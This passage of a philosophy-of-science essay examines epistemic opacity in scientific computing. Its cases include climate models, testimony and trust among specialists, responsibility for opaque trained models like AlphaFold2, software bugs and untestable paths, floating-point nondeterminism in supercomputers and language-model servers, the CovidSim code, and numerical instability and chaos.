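Cloud modelling is a good example of how much one specialist relies on another. A grid cell in HadCM3's atmosphere is roughly 300 kilometres across, far larger than most clouds, so the program cannot represent them individually. Climate scientists instead use parametrization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as replacing a process that is too small or complex to represent with a simpler mathematical description. The cloud scheme calculates how much of a cell is cloudy from the cell's average humidity and a critical humidity at which cloud begins to form. Somebody chose that critical value, which theory alone does not determine. A different choice would change the amount of cloud,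 and therefore the amount of sunlight reaching the sea surface and eventually the sea level.

An oceanographer on the team sees only the heat that reaches the surface of her model ocean. She can compare it with measurements from ships and buoys, and she would notice a large error. If the error is small, she can't tell whether it comes from the critical humidity, the numerical method or a coding mistake, so she asks the cloud specialist. He knows little about whether she has got the mixing of deep water right.

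In earlier divisions of labour in computing, the person in charge could check everything. During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony organized human computers to produce enormous mathematical tables. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* recounts that each of them had to understand only one step, while a master mathematician could in principle check them all. Probably nobody can do the same for the climate model HadCM3. This poses a difficulty for Beisbart's definition of opacity, which considers average scientists who know the model and its implementation, because perhaps only a team knows both for a climate model.

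### From inspection to testimony

None of this has to make the projection less reliable. The program computes the same figure whether or not the person reading it understands clouds, and the figure is probably more accurate because a cloud specialist wrote the cloud scheme. But errors can go unnoticed where one specialist's work connects with another's. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds while another team's was written for newton-seconds. Results are also less reliable when users apply a method to cases its makers would have warned them about, or when nobody is left who can repair it.

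Someone who can follow a calculation can trust it because she has checked it, but someone who can't has to rely on what other people tell her. She then needs reasons to think that those people are competent and honest, and she won't find them by reading the program. Hardwig therefore called the trustworthiness of the members of a research community "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

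Scientists document their work so that another expert can check it later, and they use training and peer review to prevent or catch errors. But an author has to trust that the anonymous reviewer was honest and thorough, and a reader has to trust that the documentation is truthful. Koskinen concludes, as do most philosophers who write on the subject, that these controls reduce the need for trust but do not remove it.

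### Whether experts' warrant reaches the machine

The oceanographer relies on the cloud specialist's word for his scheme and also on the computer that ran it. Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms argued in 2014 that her warrant can pass through the machine much as it passes from person to person. They build on the philosopher Tyler Burge's idea of entitlement, a right to rely on a source without having to give reasons for thinking it reliable. Someone working through a long proof relies on memory for the lines she has already proved, but the reliability of her memory is not a premise of the proof. Burge treats accepting another person's word in a similar way. On this view, experts supply the warrant when they put well-supported content into a model, and the computation transforms that content without the scientist having to justify every step again.

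Barberousse and Vorms discuss a shop clerk who enters prices into a till and collects the total it shows. He is entitled to rely on the till even if he knows nothing about its electronics. The manager has to make sure that the till works, but she may be entitled to rely on the company that supplied it. Opacity can therefore be more of a problem for one person than for another, depending on what each is trying to find out.

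Symons and Alvarado (2019) reply in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation* that science has stricter norms than everyday life. A clerk may presume that a till works, but scientists should base their trust in a simulation on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. Otherwise, simulation "risks becoming little more than speculation". They also separate the warrant for a theory from the warrant for a device built on it, so a person can have every reason to trust optics but no reason to trust a particular telescope. Alvarado later defined a simulation as a complex technical artefact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, simulations can therefore fail to work as designed, unlike abstract methods, and need lengthy refinement and calibration.

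The Hubble Space Telescope shows how this can happen. When NASA launched it in 1990, the theory behind it was sound, but its makers had polished the main mirror very precisely to the wrong shape. A lens in the device that guided the polishing was 1.3 millimetres out of place, which caused the error. Other tests had indicated a fault, but the manufacturer dismissed them as less accurate. The coffee program has the same weakness. Even if Newton's law held perfectly for a cup, the program's one-minute steps would make its results inaccurate, and an expert's assurance about the physics of cooling would not rule out that inaccuracy.

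Barberousse and Vorms have a partial defence. They deliberately set verification and validation aside because those procedures make the grounds for trust explicit, and they wanted to describe the warrant that scientists cannot easily spell out. An oceanographer who uses HadCM3's output in routine work does seem entitled to trust it without repeating anyone's tests. But someone must have tested the program first. I think Symons and Alvarado are right on this point, because testimony can pass on a warrant for trusting an artefact only after tests of the artefact have produced one.

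### Responsibility for a model that nobody understands

With trained models, there may be nobody suitable to trust at the end of the chain of testimony. Koskinen's argument for this depends on a strict sense of "trust". Because trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed and not just disappointed, she reserves the word for people who can answer for what they do. For example, we trust a bridge's engineers but only rely on the bridge. A biologist may use a microscope she doesn't understand as long as someone who deserves her trust understands it and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen calls this the necessary trust view and finds it convincing.

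She then adds Humphreys's claim about essential opacity. If no one can fully grasp how an image classifier reaches its results, no one can take full, informed responsibility for it. Scientists depend on the classifier as they do on colleagues, but they cannot hold it to account. This matters to her partly because research involves value judgements. For example, a program that screens tissue samples can err towards missed tumours or false alarms. Somebody can choose that balance and answer for it, so her worry applies better to trade-offs that nobody chose, such as greater accuracy with one laboratory's slides than with another's.

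Koskinen considers several solutions. Ronald Giere described the Hubble telescope, its computers and its staff as one large cognitive system in which only the people are responsible, but his account works only if somebody understands each part. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard hold that a scientist and her instrument can form a single extended knower, provided that she can respond when something goes wrong. With an opaque classifier, she will catch some errors and miss others. Researchers have designed a printed patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. Koskinen says a scientist would probably notice a seagull labelled as a toaster but could easily miss a subtler mistake.

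Andy Clark drops the monitoring requirement, arguing that people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen answers that science does not accept the opaque workings of a mind as a justification. Historians, for instance, don't accept a recollection as evidence without questioning it. A scientist may arrive at a claim in any way she likes, but she must then give a justification that others can examine, and an opaque model's output may have no such justification. Koskinen grants that opacity does no harm when a model only suggests a hypothesis and scientists justify it by other means.

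Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies with a counterexample, AlphaFold2, a trained model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. He argues that scientists need the model to be reliable but do not need to trust it. They do need trustworthy researchers who have established its reliability with tests adequate for the context. The model's best-known test fits this description well. In a competition called CASP, the organizers hand out sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet made public. In 2020, AlphaFold2 predicted most of these structures about as accurately as laboratory methods could. Assessors who knew how to compare protein structures could judge the entries without knowing how the network worked.

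Koskinen and Ortmann both want accountable people somewhere in the chain, but they disagree about what those people must be competent in. Koskinen assumes that taking responsibility for an instrument requires understanding how it works, while Ortmann assumes it is enough to know how to test it. However, Ortmann's testers can answer only for conditions reasonably like those they tested. An engineer who understands a bridge can predict what would happen under a load no one has tried, but nobody can do quite the same for how AlphaFold2 will perform on a protein unlike any in its training data.

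The case Koskinen treats as ordinary may be rarer than she supposes. Humphreys made his claim about simulations well before deep learning took hold, and probably no one understands the whole of HadCM3. Doctors recommended aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Koskinen could reply that aspirin is a treatment and does not produce scientific claims, but doctors did claim that it relieves pain, and they based that claim on tests and experience. I think Ortmann has the stronger argument on accountability. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) adds that demanding full transparency before accepting an AI system's outputs might be unusually strict, because human science also risks error in every inductive conclusion.

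Others think something has changed. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) holds that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, and that predictions alone count as scientific knowledge only if they can be derived from established scientific principles. It gives up the assumption that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, and draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird's account, which does not tie scientific knowledge to individuals. Bird's account is close to Hardwig's first option, that only the group knows.

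### Education and deference

Burrell recommends education as a remedy for technical illiteracy. A school course in statistics and a little programming would probably be enough to understand a published score with twelve weights. Education helps much less in a collaboration. The oceanographer could learn cloud physics, but she would have less time for the ocean and would still depend on the glaciologists. Mann and colleagues concede that people could overcome this dependence in principle but that it persists in practice, and they suggest accepting it as a necessary evil. A little education can still help a lot if it lets people ask good questions. The doctors who questioned how Epic had defined sepsis needed to know medicine but hardly any programming.

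For everything else, people have to defer to experts. Mann and colleagues add that this requires trustworthy institutions, such as legislatures, research institutes and non-governmental organizations. It also requires a way to pick the right expert. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed the evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, and the experts' credentials, interests and track records. Hospitals that adopted Epic's first sepsis model based on the company's own figures were deferring to experts who had an interest in the sale.

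When the system is a trained model, it is less clear who the experts are. If Koskinen is right, even the developers do not fully qualify, because although they know more than the user, they cannot take full responsibility for a result they can't explain. If Ortmann is right, users should defer to whoever has competently tested the model under conditions like the users' own, preferably people who do not work for its maker. Such testers may take a while to appear, as they did for Epic's first model.

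## Opacity in code, software layers and hardware

Someone can have a program's source code and the training to read it and still not know what the program does when it runs. This technical opacity affects the people who wrote the program as well as outsiders. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) sets aside secrecy and lack of expertise to examine what skilled scientists and programmers can fail to know about their own systems.

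### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, which takes more than being able to read each line. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run of the program, on particular hardware and with particular data.

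The simple coffee program shows how someone can know the algorithm without understanding how the code and hardware carry it out. Suppose its programmer chooses steps of 0.1 minutes and sets it to run while its clock is below ten minutes. That should take 100 steps. On an ordinary computer it takes 101, because the machine can't store 0.1 exactly, and after 100 additions the clock is at 9.99999999999998. The program takes one more step and prints 45.4 degrees instead of 45.6. The equation is right and every line of code looks right, so a programmer who had never seen this problem could take a long time to find the cause.

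Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, had a similar experience on a larger scale when they implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. They knew what both packages were supposed to compute, but when they compared the results, they found coding errors that, according to Creel, the field had not known about.

Cosmic rays flip single bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, even if its code has no errors. Nobody could discover this by reading the program. The builders use circuits that detect and repair the flips. In a small neural network, by contrast, a patient person can trace every calculation of a run and still not know what general rule the network has learned.

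Creel concludes that none of the three kinds of knowledge guarantees another. She argues against Humphreys that people can trace every step without understanding the whole, which is much the same point Beisbart makes. She also denies that speed makes computation opaque. Even a trivial calculation runs too fast to follow, but a programmer can read the code and the logs afterwards, unless the program is so large that there is too much to read.

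### Kludges, libraries and compilers

Some code is hard to follow because programmers wrote it in a hurry and used kludges, makeshift fixes that get a program working without any theoretical reason behind them. Suppose a new cloud module occasionally produces negative humidity, which crashes a climate model. A programmer adds a line that resets negative values to zero. The crashes stop, but the program now creates a little water out of nothing, and ten years later somebody may adjust the rainfall scheme to compensate. Although kludges are in the code, Creel counts them as obstacles to knowing the algorithm. After enough of them, the program no longer carries out the algorithm its programmers intended.

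Scientists also rely on a lot of code they have never read. Python, a popular language in science, has ready-made functions for integration (adding up a quantity over a range). Creel notes that these functions accept many types of data and may not treat them as the programmer expects, but still return a number with no error message. The programmer can check her own code line by line and miss the mistake, because it comes from a mismatch between her assumptions and code that somebody else wrote.

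The compiler sits below the libraries. It translates code into instructions for the processor and often rearranges it to run faster. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported on three years of feeding randomly generated programs to compilers for the language C. Every compiler they tested had silently produced wrong instructions from valid code. Programmers accept these hidden layers because they make it possible to write programs, such as climate models, that nobody could write in machine code.

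### Too many paths to test

A branch is a point where a program does one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. One branch allows two paths through the program, two branches allow four, and *n* independent two-way branches allow up to 2ⁿ. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, build an argument about scientific knowledge on this growth. They estimate that real software has about one branch for every ten lines. A program of *M* lines with one branch every *N* lines then has

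$$2^{M/N}$$

possible paths. For 1,000 lines that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Someone who tested one path per second would need some ten trillion times the age of the universe, and most scientific programs have more than 50,000 lines.

Symons and Horner put the practical limit of complete testing at roughly 300 lines. They allow five to ten years for testing a program of that length, but its 2³⁰ paths, about a billion, would take 34 years at one per second. The error hardly matters, because adding a few dozen lines would make complete testing infeasible on either estimate.

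They conclude that nobody can characterize how often a large program goes wrong and under what conditions. In other sciences, a random sample of about a hundred cases is often enough to test a hypothesis about errors. They argue that this method doesn't work for software, because statistical theory assumes random variables and branching code need not behave like a random variable. For example, a program can be correct on a million paths and have a wrong sign on another.

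This goes too far, because a tester can sample inputs instead of paths. If she draws 3,000 inputs at random from those that users supply, and the program handles all of them correctly, she can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs of that kind, however many paths there are. But she has to be able to recognize a wrong answer, and future inputs have to resemble the sample. Scientists often can't meet either condition, because they use simulations where nobody knows the answer, such as for a climate with twice as much carbon dioxide. So the argument is strongest for programs that scientists apply to new conditions. Symons and Horner accept that testers may be able to certify a program for conditions identical to those of the tests.

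They also consider several solutions. A second program could run the tests automatically, but somebody would have to test that program too. Code that checks for errors adds branches of its own. Engineers can keep the number of paths small from the start, as makers of pacemakers typically do, but this would rule out most climate models. Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, which covers every path at once. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, argue that no method works for all software. A method can still succeed in particular cases. Yang and colleagues, for example, found no wrong-code errors in the latest version of CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved most of it correct.

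### The same input with different results

So far the program has at least done the same thing every time. That often fails on large machines, and the reason goes back to the way computers store numbers. A tenth has no finite form in binary, just as a third has none in decimal, so the machine stores a nearby value and rounds again after each operation. The order of additions then affects the result:

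$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001$$

$$0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6$$

In (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, the first addition gives 0.30000000000000004, and the excess remains after the second. In 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), the first addition gives exactly 0.5, so there is no excess to carry forward. The two results differ by about one part in five quadrillion. A supercomputer divides long sums among thousands of processors and may combine the partial results in whatever order they arrive, and that order can change from run to run.

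Ludwig (2019), of the German Climate Computing Center, presented four runs of a climate program in *Bitwise Reproducibility (with Exascale Machines)*. Each run simulated 100 days from identical input, but the results differed. Ludwig attributes the differences to a combination of three things: the processor handled several numbers at once, it merged multiplications and additions so that it rounded once instead of twice, and the system assigned memory afresh in each run. Where the numbers are stored in memory can affect which ones the processor groups together, and so the order in which it adds them. *Reproducing Simulations* (Formánek 2025) uses the same four runs to ask how much reproducibility scientists should expect.

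In the water-vapour case that Kaminski, Resch and Küster describe, nobody could tell whether the cause was technical or mathematical. Ludwig can identify a technical cause, but it explains only where the differences started. Their eventual size also depends on the equations, because chaotic equations amplify tiny differences.

Scientists can often prevent such variation if they accept slower runs. The developers of the climate model ICON require results that agree to the last bit however they divide the globe among processors. According to Ludwig, this kind of requirement rules out optimized libraries, heavy compiler optimization and shifting work between processors during a run. In his example, stronger optimization cut the running time from 10 minutes 30 seconds to 8 minutes 41 seconds.

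The main benefit of bitwise reproducibility is that it makes bugs visible. If a parallel run has to match a single-processor run exactly, any difference means something has gone wrong. If developers tolerated small differences, they could mistake a real fault for rounding error. In *Bitwise reproducibility in ocean models*, the developer jorgeg94 describes colleagues who insist on an exact match while they move an ocean model to graphics processors, and who have reported many bugs to the compiler's makers along the way.

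Formánek reports that experts in high-performance computing do not agree on whether such variation is a problem. One proposed rule is to accept it if it is small compared with the errors in the model and the measurements. The rule is sensible, but scientists can apply it only if they can estimate those errors separately, and sometimes the simulation is their main source of information about what it represents. Ludwig (2024) later raised the possibility that the problem disappears for climate, which is the statistics of weather. The developers of the American climate model CESM take roughly this approach, checking whether new runs are statistically distinguishable from a large set of trusted ones. The check has exposed an error in a compiler upgrade and a wrong input value in a sea-ice model.

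Language models vary in the same way. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At a setting called temperature zero, they always choose the highest-scoring token, so the same question should always get the same answer. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

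The differences arose because the server processes several people's requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can determine which one is chosen, and all the text that follows depends on that choice. He's team rewrote the relevant operations so that the order no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the server took longer to produce them.

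An ordinary user of such a service therefore cannot have run transparency, even if its owner publishes the weights and the code, because the answer depends partly on how many other people are using the server. The variation can affect accuracy as well as wording. Jiayi Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that changing the batch size and the number and type of graphics processors could shift a small reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9 per cent. A developer who compares two models on different machines could easily mistake such a shift for an improvement.

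### Whether anyone can trace an error to its module

When a climate model disagrees with observations, its developers want to know which part is at fault. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that such models are so complex that understanding them analytically is extremely difficult or even impossible. They call the problem confirmation holism, since data can count for or against only the whole model. Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, summarizes the three causes they identify: kludging; generative entrenchment, meaning that models inherit features from their predecessors that are hard to change; and fuzzy modularity, in which modules for different parts of the climate interact so continuously that no clean boundary separates them.

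Fuzzy modularity is the most important of these for tracing errors. Suppose the cloud module lets in too much sunlight and the ocean module carries too much heat into deep water. The errors cancel, so the sea surface has the right temperature. If a scientist then corrects the clouds, the surface becomes too cold and the model fits the data worse. She might reasonably conclude that her correction was a mistake, because she can't see from the output that the ocean module is at fault.

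Newman thinks this opacity results from building software badly. He grants that nobody can check every path through a large program, but says that nobody needs to if its architects have divided it into manageable components with clear interfaces. Programmers who take short cuts to get a system working incur "technical debt", which means more errors and maintenance later. He cites a study of one large, long-lived software system in which defects that spanned several components needed more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within one component, and were six to eight times as likely to persist from one release to the next.

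These figures support his advice about architecture, but they don't quite answer Lenhard and Winsberg, because the cancelling errors in the clouds and the ocean could occur in well-organized code. Modellers tune many uncertain values, such as the critical humidity at which cloud forms, until the model matches the observed climate, which fits each module to the faults of the others. Lenhard (2018) argues more generally, in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, that parametrization, tuning and kludging are to some extent unavoidable in complex simulations, and that all three erode modularity.

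The claim that tracing errors might be impossible looks weaker. In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, O'Loughlin (2023) replies that climate scientists do diagnose errors successfully, perhaps because they have a working knowledge of their models that they can't fully spell out. He suggests that they state in advance what errors they expect and compile a repertoire of known ones. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) proposes a good test, using the recent models whose equilibrium climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) was too high.

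One of these models was CESM2, with a sensitivity above 5 degrees. In 2022 Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran it with different versions of its cloud schemes and compared the results with evidence from the last ice age, which the model had simulated as far too cold. They traced the excess cooling to the new schemes for cloud processes and ice formation. Removing an inappropriate limit on the number of ice particles in clouds and shortening the time step for cloud calculations lowered the sensitivity to about 4 degrees, and the model still matched the warming of the twentieth century. So scientists can sometimes trace an error to a few lines of code in one module, though here they needed evidence from a different climate and a lot of computing time.

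### The CovidSim code

Both sides of this dispute can find support in CovidSim, the epidemic simulation that a team at Imperial College London used for its Report 9 of 16 March 2020. The model predicted about half a million deaths in the United Kingdom if the government did nothing. The British government ordered a lockdown a week later. The team did not publish the code at first. The forum thread *COVID-19 CovidSim Model* reproduces posts by John Carmack, a programmer who helped with the code, in which he wrote that it had been a single 15,000-line file that people had worked on for a decade.

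Programmers tidied the code before its release, but software engineers still called the public version "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020). *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling* (2020), a more measured account, reports that the public code had about 10,000 executable statements in some 30 files, with half of the code in a single file. About half of the code was extremely complex, mostly because of nested "if" statements, and the program did little to check whether its inputs were plausible. It had no public specification or test plan. By Symons and Horner's rule of thumb, a program of that size has around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ paths, a number with 302 digits.

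Stephen Eglen, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, then checked whether the code could produce the published results, and confirms in Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* that it did. He used the reworked version because the code behind the original report was not public, and the University of Cambridge notes that he did not review the epidemiology. His check showed that the main findings did not depend on one particular run or on one team's computer. It could not show that the code was correct, because a program with errors can produce the same wrong results each time it runs.

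Wouter Edeling and colleagues examined the CovidSim model itself in 2021. They could reproduce Report 9 exactly with the original version in one cloud environment but not on a Linux machine, a small example of missing run transparency. For the main study, as Edeling and Crommelin explain, they treated the model's parameters as random variables instead of fixed numbers and looked at how widely the predictions varied. Of the 940 parameters, they identified the 19 to which the results were most sensitive, and found that the model could magnify uncertainty about these inputs by up to 300 per cent.

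*Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports that three parameters accounted for half of the variation: the disease's latency period, the delay before an infected person self-isolates, and the effectiveness of social distancing. A government adviser would learn more from that list than from reading all 10,000 statements. The predictions also fitted the observed data badly, and uncertainty in the parameters did not fully explain why. The model's structure or the assumed policies might also have been at fault.

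Newman is right about much of this. A specification, smaller files and proper tests would have made CovidSim far easier to understand, and the team could have produced them with more time and money. The team found out which of the 940 parameters mattered by running the program many times; better code would not have shown this. A modest form of Lenhard and Winsberg's problem remained. The model as a whole did not match the data, and ranking its inputs could not show which of its assumptions were at fault.

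### Faults that nobody finds

Technical opacity affects a program's reliability more directly than secrecy or missing expertise, because it lets faults remain and keep producing wrong results. Secrecy and missing expertise need not change the program's output. Kludges can introduce faults and make existing ones harder to find.

It is hard to say how common such faults are, because people can count only the ones they find. *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling* claims that informal development leads to at least ten times as many errors as development to a recognized standard. The studies it cites date from the 1970s and early 1980s, so the figure may be out of date. Symons and Horner cite the software researcher Les Hatton, who found in 1997 that about 15 large scientific programs gave results with at most one reliable digit. This can't be true of all scientific software,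 since weather services can forecast tomorrow's temperature to within a few degrees. Symons and Horner also give the example of nbody6, a widely used simulator of gravity among many bodies. Its roughly 30,000 lines contained some 10,000 places where the arithmetic mixed numbers of different precision, and removing the mixing changed the results.

Even a well-tested program can fail when people use it under new conditions. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 destroyed itself less than a minute into its first flight because of code reused from Ariane 4. The code, which had no purpose after lift-off, converted a measurement of sideways speed into a format that could hold numbers only up to 32,767. The measurement had never exceeded that limit on Ariane 4, but it did on Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory.

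The most promising way to find hidden faults is to have different people write the same program and compare the results, as the cosmologists did with CLASS and CAMB. This method is limited because people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently, ran each version on a million test cases, and found that several versions failed on the same case far more often than expected by chance. Still, comparing independent programs can catch faults that running one program twice, as Eglen did with CovidSim, would almost certainly miss.

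## Opacity in the mathematics of simulation

Suppose a team has fixed everything that CovidSim's critics complained about. The code matches its specification, the compiler makes no mistakes, and every run gives identical results. The team may still be unable to say how close those results are to what its equations imply. This mathematical opacity comes from the kind of equations the program solves and has little to do with how carefully people write the program.

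### Whether this opacity is new

Kaminski, Resch and Küster think that mathematical opacity is the only kind peculiar to simulation, as Beisbart also reports. Dependence on instruments and teams can't be what sets simulation apart, because researchers who never run a simulation depend on them too. An astronomer relies on the electronics of a camera she could not repair, and a physicist at CERN relies on thousands of colleagues. *Looking Inside Simulation's Black Box*, HLRS's account of a 2018 workshop at the Stuttgart computing centre, similarly describes social causes of opacity as common to almost all research, and the combination of advanced mathematics with computing as a source unique to computer-intensive work.

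Before computers, people could follow the mathematics used in science. Imbert (2019), in *The Multidimensional Epistemology of Computer Simulations*, observes that scientists then fitted their methods, and even the things they studied, to human powers of reasoning. Someone who derives the coffee formula from Newton's law can follow every line, and she can also see from the formula how the answer depends on the inputs. For example, doubling *k* halves the time the coffee takes to reach any given temperature. A run of the coffee program gives one number for one value of *k*, and she has to run it again to learn about another value.

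Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss see nothing philosophically new here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they divide the problem into whether the model suits its target, which is an old question about models, and whether the computed solution is accurate enough, which is a question for mathematicians. Imbert replies that an old question about a new object can still be a new problem, since a mathematician who solves a new type of equation has achieved something even though people have always solved equations. Frigg and Reiss's argument also depends largely on whether scientists can answer the two questions separately, which Eric Winsberg denies.

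"Mathematical opacity" covers several difficulties that can occur independently. A run may have too many steps to check, the equations it solves may differ from the ones the scientists started with, or its results may depend on tiny differences.

### More steps than anyone can check

A single modern graphics processor can perform 10¹³ operations in about a second. A person checking one operation per second without stopping would need about 317,000 years to check them all. A million people working eight-hour days could do it in just under a year, but each would see only a millionth of the operations, and they would surely make more mistakes than the processor.

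The philosophical debate about such numbers started with the four-colour proof, Tymoczko's example of a proof that nobody can survey. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They supposed that some maps needed five colours. The smallest such map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a long list. Their computer showed that each arrangement was reducible, meaning that any map that contained it and needed five colours could be shrunk to a smaller map that also needed five. The smallest map needing five colours therefore can't exist.

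Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know this theorem partly by experiment, because they have to rely on evidence that the computer worked. Paul Teller objected, in Beisbart's summary, that Appel and Haken did survey all the configurations, with a computer's help. Teller's view gained some support in 2005, when Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in which a proof-checking program verified every step, including those Appel and Haken had done by hand. Mathematicians still have to trust the checker, but its core is small and people have tested it on many other proofs.

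Beisbart notes that one could take a view like Teller's about simulations. The view would achieve less there than it does for the proof, where each configuration is either reducible or not, and the theorem follows if the computer is right about all of them. If a second machine rechecked all 10¹³ operations of a weather forecast and found no mistake, this would show only that the first machine had followed its instructions. The result could still be far from the solution of the weather equations.

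### Equations changed to fit a grid

The equations for air, water and heat describe quantities that vary smoothly in space and time. A computer can store only a finite list of numbers, so programmers divide space into cells and time into steps, and replace rates of change with differences between neighbouring values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, strictly speaking, the program no longer solves the original equations.

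Jebeile and Ardourel, in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, explain what mathematicians require of the discrete equations that replace differential equations in a simulation. A replacement is consistent if the error from a single step vanishes as the cells and time steps shrink. It is stable if the computed values stay within a fixed bound, however many steps the program takes. It converges, which is what scientists want, if the largest error over the whole run vanishes as the cells and time steps shrink.

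The rule in the coffee program is consistent, but it is stable only if the steps are short enough. With steps of 25 minutes, each step multiplies the gap between the coffee's temperature and the room's by 1 − *k*Δ*t* = −1.5, so coffee that starts at 90 degrees goes to −85 and then to 177.5. Any step longer than 20 minutes makes the swings grow without limit. The error is obvious when coffee reaches −85 degrees, but in a weather model the same kind of fault can start in one cell and look plausible for a while.

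For linear schemes, a theorem named after Peter Lax guarantees convergence if the scheme is both consistent and stable. The theorem does not cover the equations of the atmosphere, which are nonlinear because the wind transports its own momentum. Norman Phillips ran into the consequences in the first simulation of the atmosphere's general circulation, published in 1956. It produced a realistic jet stream, but after a few simulated weeks the flow broke up into noise. Shorter time steps do not cure this kind of failure. When waves in the flow interact, they create shorter waves, and any that are too short for the grid appear in the computation as spurious longer waves. The energy of these spurious waves builds up until it overwhelms the simulated weather.

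In 1966, Akio Arakawa published a remedy that changed the discrete equations. His new rule for how the flow carries its own spin from cell to cell, now known as the Arakawa operator, prevented the computation itself from increasing the total kinetic energy or the total squared spin. The noise therefore could not grow without limit, and the runs stayed stable.

Johannes Lenhard (2007) stresses that Arakawa treated kinetic energy as conserved, although friction in the real atmosphere turns some of it into heat. This makes the operator sound more fictional than it is, because the exact equations for two-dimensional flow without friction conserve both quantities. Arakawa restored a property that earlier schemes had lost, and modellers can add friction separately. But Lenhard is right that closeness to the original equations did not determine the choice, because many discrete rules approach the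 same equations as the grid gets finer. Arakawa picked one for how it behaved on grids coarse enough for the available computers.

Other changes have no counterpart in the theory. In 1950 John von Neumann and Robert Richtmyer added an artificial viscosity to the equations they used to compute shock waves, which are far thinner than a grid cell. This extra stickiness spreads the shock over several cells. The artificial viscosity disappears as the grid gets finer, but no grid is infinitely fine, so every result contains a little of it.

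The mathematics of a simulation could be opaque even before there were computers. During the First World War, Lewis Fry Richardson calculated a six-hour weather forecast by hand for part of central Europe. His forecast gave a rise in air pressure of 145 hectopascals, although the barometer had hardly moved. Every step could be inspected, and the arithmetic was not the main problem. Richardson blamed the wind data. Decades later, Peter Lynch repeated the calculation and found that the starting winds and pressures were slightly out of balance, which set off huge spurious waves. With balanced data, the same method gave a change of about one hectopascal.

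### Small differences that grow

In 1963 Edward Lorenz published a drastically simplified model of a layer of fluid heated from below:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

Here *x* measures how fast the fluid turns over, and *y* and *z* describe temperature differences within it. Formánek uses these equations to show how hard it can be to find the cause of a discrepancy. He solves them numerically from two starting points that differ by one part in 100,000, then compares solutions from two numerical methods, RK45 and LSODA. RK45 samples the rates of change several times within each step. LSODA uses values from earlier steps and switches between two families of formulas during the calculation.

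With these settings, a small difference between two solutions doubles on average about every 0.77 units of time. A difference of 0.00001 therefore grows to about 10 after some 15 units, which is large given that *x* only ranges between roughly −20 and 20. Changing the method has much the same effect as changing the starting point, because the two methods make slightly different errors in their first steps and the equations magnify the difference. Extra precision doesn't help much, since making the initial difference a thousand times smaller postpones the disagreement by only seven or eight units. In the coffee program, differences shrink, so an error of one degree in the starting temperature leaves an error of only 0.35 degrees after ten one-minute steps.

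Formánek lists three possible causes when two runs of an atmospheric model drift apart: the atmosphere itself may depend sensitively on its starting state, the equations may be sensitive even if the atmosphere is not, or the numerical method may be unstable. He also quotes a puzzle from the philosopher Peter Smith. People may believe that a system is sensitive because of computer results, but if it is, they have less reason to trust those results.

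In 1999 Warwick Tucker proved that the Lorenz equations really are chaotic. His proof used a computer, but the program kept an upper and a lower bound on every number, so rounding errors could not invalidate the result. Formánek also mentions an analogue computer for the same equations. Its voltages vary continuously, so time steps and digital rounding cannot affect its results. Formánek says that nobody knows how to construct a proof like Tucker's for most models that scientists use.

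Even so, chaos makes only some results unreliable. Both methods trace the same butterfly-shaped region and give nearly the same long-run average of *z*. Predicting *x* at time 40 requires extraordinarily precise arithmetic, but the average may be quite accurate without it.

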